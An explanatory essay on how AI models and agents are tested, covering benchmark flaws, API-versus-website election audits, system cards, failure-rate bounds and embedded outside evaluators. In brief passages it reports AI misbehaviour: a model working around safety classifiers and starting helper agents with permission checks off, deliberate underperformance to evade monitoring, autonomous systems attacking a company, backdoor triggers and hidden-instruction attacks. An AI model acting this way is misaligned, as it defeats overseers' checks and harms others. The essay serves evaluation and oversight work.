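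The paper reports that τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, counted empty responses as successes, and that SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, had too few test cases to catch wrong solutions. If the refund assistant's grader looks only at the accounts, an agent that does nothing passes every test case in which no refund is due. If there are 30 such cases out of 100, it scores 30%. Running such an agent takes minutes and should be part of checking any agent benchmark. The paper's checklist also covers how developers report their benchmarks.

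The sample tests in the 2026 paper by Dobslaw and colleagues show how easily a test can give the wrong result. One test requires DroidAgent to finish in fewer than 20 actions. The only run with GPT-3.5 that the results table lists as a success took 20, so the test would fail it. The sample code for repeated runs also has no step that resets the app, so the flashcards from the first success could still be on the screen in the next run, which might then pass without the agent doing anything. Dobslaw and colleagues describe the code as simplified, but anyone who copies it would need to add a reset.

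### The same chatbot through two routes

Testers can use a chatbot on its website or send questions to the model through the developer interface (API). The website adds the company's system prompt, tools and filters, many of which developers have to supply themselves when they use the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, argues that API benchmarks therefore reveal too little about how chatbots behave with real users. Because companies can update their systems without announcing it, a fair comparison has to test both routes at about the same time.

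*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models through both the API and the public website. The answers through the API showed less hostility, although one might expect the website to have stronger safety restrictions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) examines the problem for benchmarks in general and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

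A test of chatbots before the US midterm elections in November 2026 led to a dispute about this. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results for seven AI services, tested with questions from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

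NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test that partly used Claude's API. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive as a result. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit behind the test, said it got similar results on the website.

According to Anthropic's April update, the website gives Claude a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality and shows people with questions about voting a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. With web search enabled, Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 test questions about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Without a search, a model can only use what it learned in training, which may be out of date. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were correct.

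The route could therefore affect both the answer and what the voter does next. A voter who gets a wrong deadline may still find the right one through the banner, but a test that grades only the text would count an error even then. The nonprofit's comparison is evidence that the API was not the main reason for Claude's poor result. To settle the matter, testers could send the same questions through both routes on the same day, repeat each several times and record whether the model searched and whether the banner appeared. The timing matters because current facts about a race have to come from web pages that the model finds and selects, as *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains.

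Tests can also vary the user's account. States United's *AI and Elections* tested a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI in an account with a history of reading sceptical material about elections. Neither ChatGPT nor Google's AI consistently directed voters to their state's official election website in any of these conditions.

### What memory changes

A new account contains no memories, so testing with one cannot show how a chatbot responds to someone who has used it for a year. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test run in the ChatGPT accounts of 160 American users. A browser extension asked each political question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told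 whether memory was on.

Repeating the questions was essential because ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance. Suppose one user's answers score 1 and 0 with memory, and 0 and −1 without it. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives differences of 1, 2, 0 and 1 points, or 1 on average. But the two answers without memory also differ by 1 point, so chance alone could explain the whole difference.

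Across all users, answers with and without memory differed from each other by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two answers without memory did. On average, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on.

The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. The ratings also depend on language models, which may share a bias. Still, a test through the API would have missed the effect. A comparable test of the refund assistant would run the same request in a new account and in accounts with long histories, including one in which staff once made an exception.

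### After release

Tests before release depend on guesses about what people will ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. At that rate, 250,000 conversations would contain only about 25 such requests, too few to estimate reliably how often the answers are biased.

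According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day concerned elections or voting, about ten times the earlier share. People were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in lesser-known contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The topics Anthropic listed for its search tests in April included "key races" but neither judicial races nor ballot measures. Monitoring can thus show testers which questions to add, but these figures do not measure whether Claude's answers were right.

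Release can also expose faults that earlier tests missed, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery and the misrouted requests to Claude. Ma and colleagues expect this especially with faults that build up over time, such as outdated knowledge or information that leaks from one conversation into another. They recommend turning recorded failures into new tests to catch the same fault if it returns.

Complaints would be a biased measure of the refund assistant's errors, because customers who are wrongly refused a refund will complain, but few will report money they should not have received. The shop can automatically compare every message that promises a refund with the payment records. To find wrong decisions, staff also have to read a random sample of all conversations. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 200 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance.

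## Judging a test report

A test result depends on many choices that the published score does not show. Anyone who wants to rely on a report should look in it for answers to these questions:

- Which artefacts did the testers examine: the data, the training code, the serving engine or only the finished model?
- Which version did they test? A useful answer gives the snapshot, precision, system prompt and reasoning effort.
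- Which properties did they check, and what decided whether an output was right?
- Which fields and languages did the inputs come from, and do they resemble the intended use?
- Did the testers use the public website, the API or an internal copy?
- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and who could edit or block the report?
- What did the testers leave out? This includes results they obtained but did not publish, such as the scores of Meta's other private versions on LMArena.

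### A closed and an open model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, but some of these answers are easy to find. The two models have identical weights, but Fable, the public one, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Each section names the configuration that Anthropic tested, normally in its final snapshot. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators also tested other iterations, some without training to refuse harmful requests, so not all of their results apply to the released model.

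Whether Mythos has any safeguards is important but unclear. The card's summary describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, but the methods section describes it as having none.

The table compares the card with what Ai2 and outside researchers have published about Olmo 3, the open model described earlier. "No section" means the card's contents list has no entry for the subject, though Anthropic may still have tested it privately.

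| Artefact or property | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Cleaning described in a few lines, no test results | Cleaning described in detail; anyone can download and test the data |
| Post-training data and environments | A review of reward hacking, lying and awareness of graders | Public; Bhalla and colleagues found pairs that rewarded unsafe answers |
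| Reward model | No section | Judging model named (Qwen3 32B), so anyone can test it |
| Training code | No section | Public, with experiments that compare training recipes |
| Frameworks and serving engine | No section | Ai2 corrected a mismatch between vLLM and its training software |
| Finished model: correctness | Code, mathematics, science, medicine, law and office work | Mathematics, reasoning, code, knowledge and chat |
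| Finished model: robustness to harmless changes | No section | Random variation between runs measured |
| Finished model: fairness | Political even-handedness and BBQ | Not in the main results |
| Finished model: privacy | No section | Not in the main results |
| Finished model: security | Harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in other content | A group of safety benchmarks |
| Finished model: efficiency | Cost per task on some benchmarks | Processors and training time |
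| Finished model: interpretability | Analyses of the model's internals | Not in the main results |
| Application | Claude's website with its system prompt; coding, browser and computer use | Tool use |

Anthropic published far more about how its finished model behaves, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from the card about whether the training code or the serving engine worked correctly. An outsider can check Olmo's data and code directly, though someone still has to do it. Neither column contains a privacy test. Even a filled cell can be weaker evidence than it appears, since accuracy on BBQ may mostly reflect how well a model reasons.

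Reports also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and 19 days later corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test. According to the card, its scores for older models may also come from later versions than those tested at launch.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose a model passes all of n independent tests. It may still have a failure rate p above zero, because a model that seldom fails can pass many tests by luck. The chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

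$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3/1,000 = 0.3%, so a service with a million conversations a day could still fail in up to 3,000 of them.

Some known faults are much rarer than that. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found that in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. Even at a rate of 0.01%, 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of finding no case. Testers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

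The bound also depends on assumptions that are easy to violate. If the 1,000 tests are 100 questions asked ten times each, and the model always repeats its answer, then n is 100 and the bound is 3%. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. A new snapshot or system prompt needs its own tests.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of input tested. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures on 600 single election prompts, which would put the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.5%, but its failure rate in the simulated influence campaigns was 12 times that bound. OpenAI added a similar caution to its card six days after publication: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

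For security, even a low failure rate can be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success and attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from failures would need fewer attempts.

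### Is it enough to test the finished model?

Many published reports cover little besides the finished model, and there is a plausible argument for this:

1. A model affects people only through its behaviour.
2. The finished model determines that behaviour.
3. Tests can show how the finished model will behave.
4. A fault in the data or code therefore either changes the behaviour, and tests will reveal it, or does no harm.

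Unfinished models can also do harm, because companies run them internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, argues that testing the last version before release could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it now works inside OpenAI, but that does not affect whether its point about timing is correct. The argument could still hold if it required developers to test every version before anyone uses it.

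A finished model's behaviour also depends on the software and hardware that run it. Anthropic's misrouted requests and vLLM's error with Gemma 3 gave people worse answers even though the weights had not changed. Some faults appear only with one processor, batch size or setting, so a test under other conditions would not reveal them. Testers can find some of these faults by testing the live service, but they cannot try every combination.

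Rare triggers, such as a phrase that activates a planted backdoor, are harder to find. A three-word trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000³ = 10¹² possibilities, so a tester who tries a million of them has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Access to more artefacts gives testers other ways to look for hidden behaviour, though in Anthropic's auditing game nobody could determine how much the data and the model's internals each helped.

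Nobody can repair a fault without locating it, and a failed test of the finished model doesn't show where the fault is. Some faults may not cause a visible failure, such as the silent ones that Plumbline found in training runs that looked healthy.

The best argument for testing the finished model first is that testing everything else is impossible. At 250 words a minute, one person would need over 30,000 years to read the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. In the study by Ye and colleagues, researchers who looked at samples of training data were poor at predicting the effects. Many faults in the data may also never matter. Tests of the finished model can catch harmful faults of any origin, including kinds that nobody has thought of, and outsiders can often run them without the developer's help. A tester with a small budget should therefore start there.

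This reply is convincing for reading data but much less so for checking code. TTrace, for example, exposed one fault in under a minute. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took nearly a million processor-hours, or about $2 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A check with a 1% chance of preventing one complete repeat of that training would save $20,000 on average, far more than most of these checks cost to run. A customer can reasonably concentrate on the finished service, but a developer saves very little by skipping the code checks.

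### What companies disclose

Outsiders can send questions to most commercial models and inspect the weights of open ones. For other information, they depend on the developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models and their practices. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

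The most opaque areas included training data, computing power, how people use the models and what effects this has. Companies disclosed more about evaluations, but often too little for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot judge how much this overlap may have raised the scores.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, explains that the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish, so some of the decline is real.

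A company that releases a model's weights may still disclose little else about it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released weights but averaged only 30 points on the index. The index measures disclosure, so a company that tests its code carefully but publishes nothing about those tests gets no credit for them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Since autumn 2026, a few outside organisations have had access to information that companies do not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, including details of training.

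The team has six members and can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

The first results show how much that exception can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

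Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot weigh it. This is a serious limitation because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is about the pace of research, so it does not show that Claude's training code is free of silent faults.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's description of the access, which can include source code, training data and intermediate versions where an assessment needs them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded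 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further terms:

| Organisation | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether they do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; to use what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
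| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Model internals, in order to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; no payment; no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

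These assessments do much more than question a finished model. Apollo's study of training incentives tests the objective, and Goodfire's debugging could find faults in the training program. But all four organizations focus on alignment and safeguards, and none has announced a general check of the frameworks or of whether the code computes what it should.

The access is also narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.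 It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for access like that of senior staff who do similar risk assessments, full editorial control, protection from retaliation and several evaluators with different expertise. It allows time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as security and privacy. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask it to redact any "non-public information", a much broader category. Transluce will at least report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

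### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page example. It gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest of three ranges, and names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. OpenAI describes filters for quality, duplicates, illegal content and personal information, but gives no figures for how much they removed or how often they failed.

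The form has no fields for data test results, training code or frameworks. Readers can learn from it roughly where the data came from, which matters for copyright, but not whether the data are sound. The Act separately requires many developers to keep technical documentation on the training and testing process, the evaluation results and how they selected and cleaned the data. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public normally does not see it.

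The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published guidance that covers more artefacts. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. A 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, describes methods for testing AI systems, including metamorphic testing and neuron coverage, but technical reports contain no binding requirements. A company can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but this concerns how the company manages its AI work and is no evidence that a particular model's training code is correct. All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

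The commitments in the United States are recent and still vague. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI says its four agreements meet its commitments under the Accord. If they do, a company can meet those commitments without a general outside check of its training code or frameworks.

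Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also points out that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. For now, a large customer can partly make up for this by using its contract to require the developer to state, for each model version, whether it compared the training code with an independent reference, which serving engine it tested and when it last repeated the tests on the live service.
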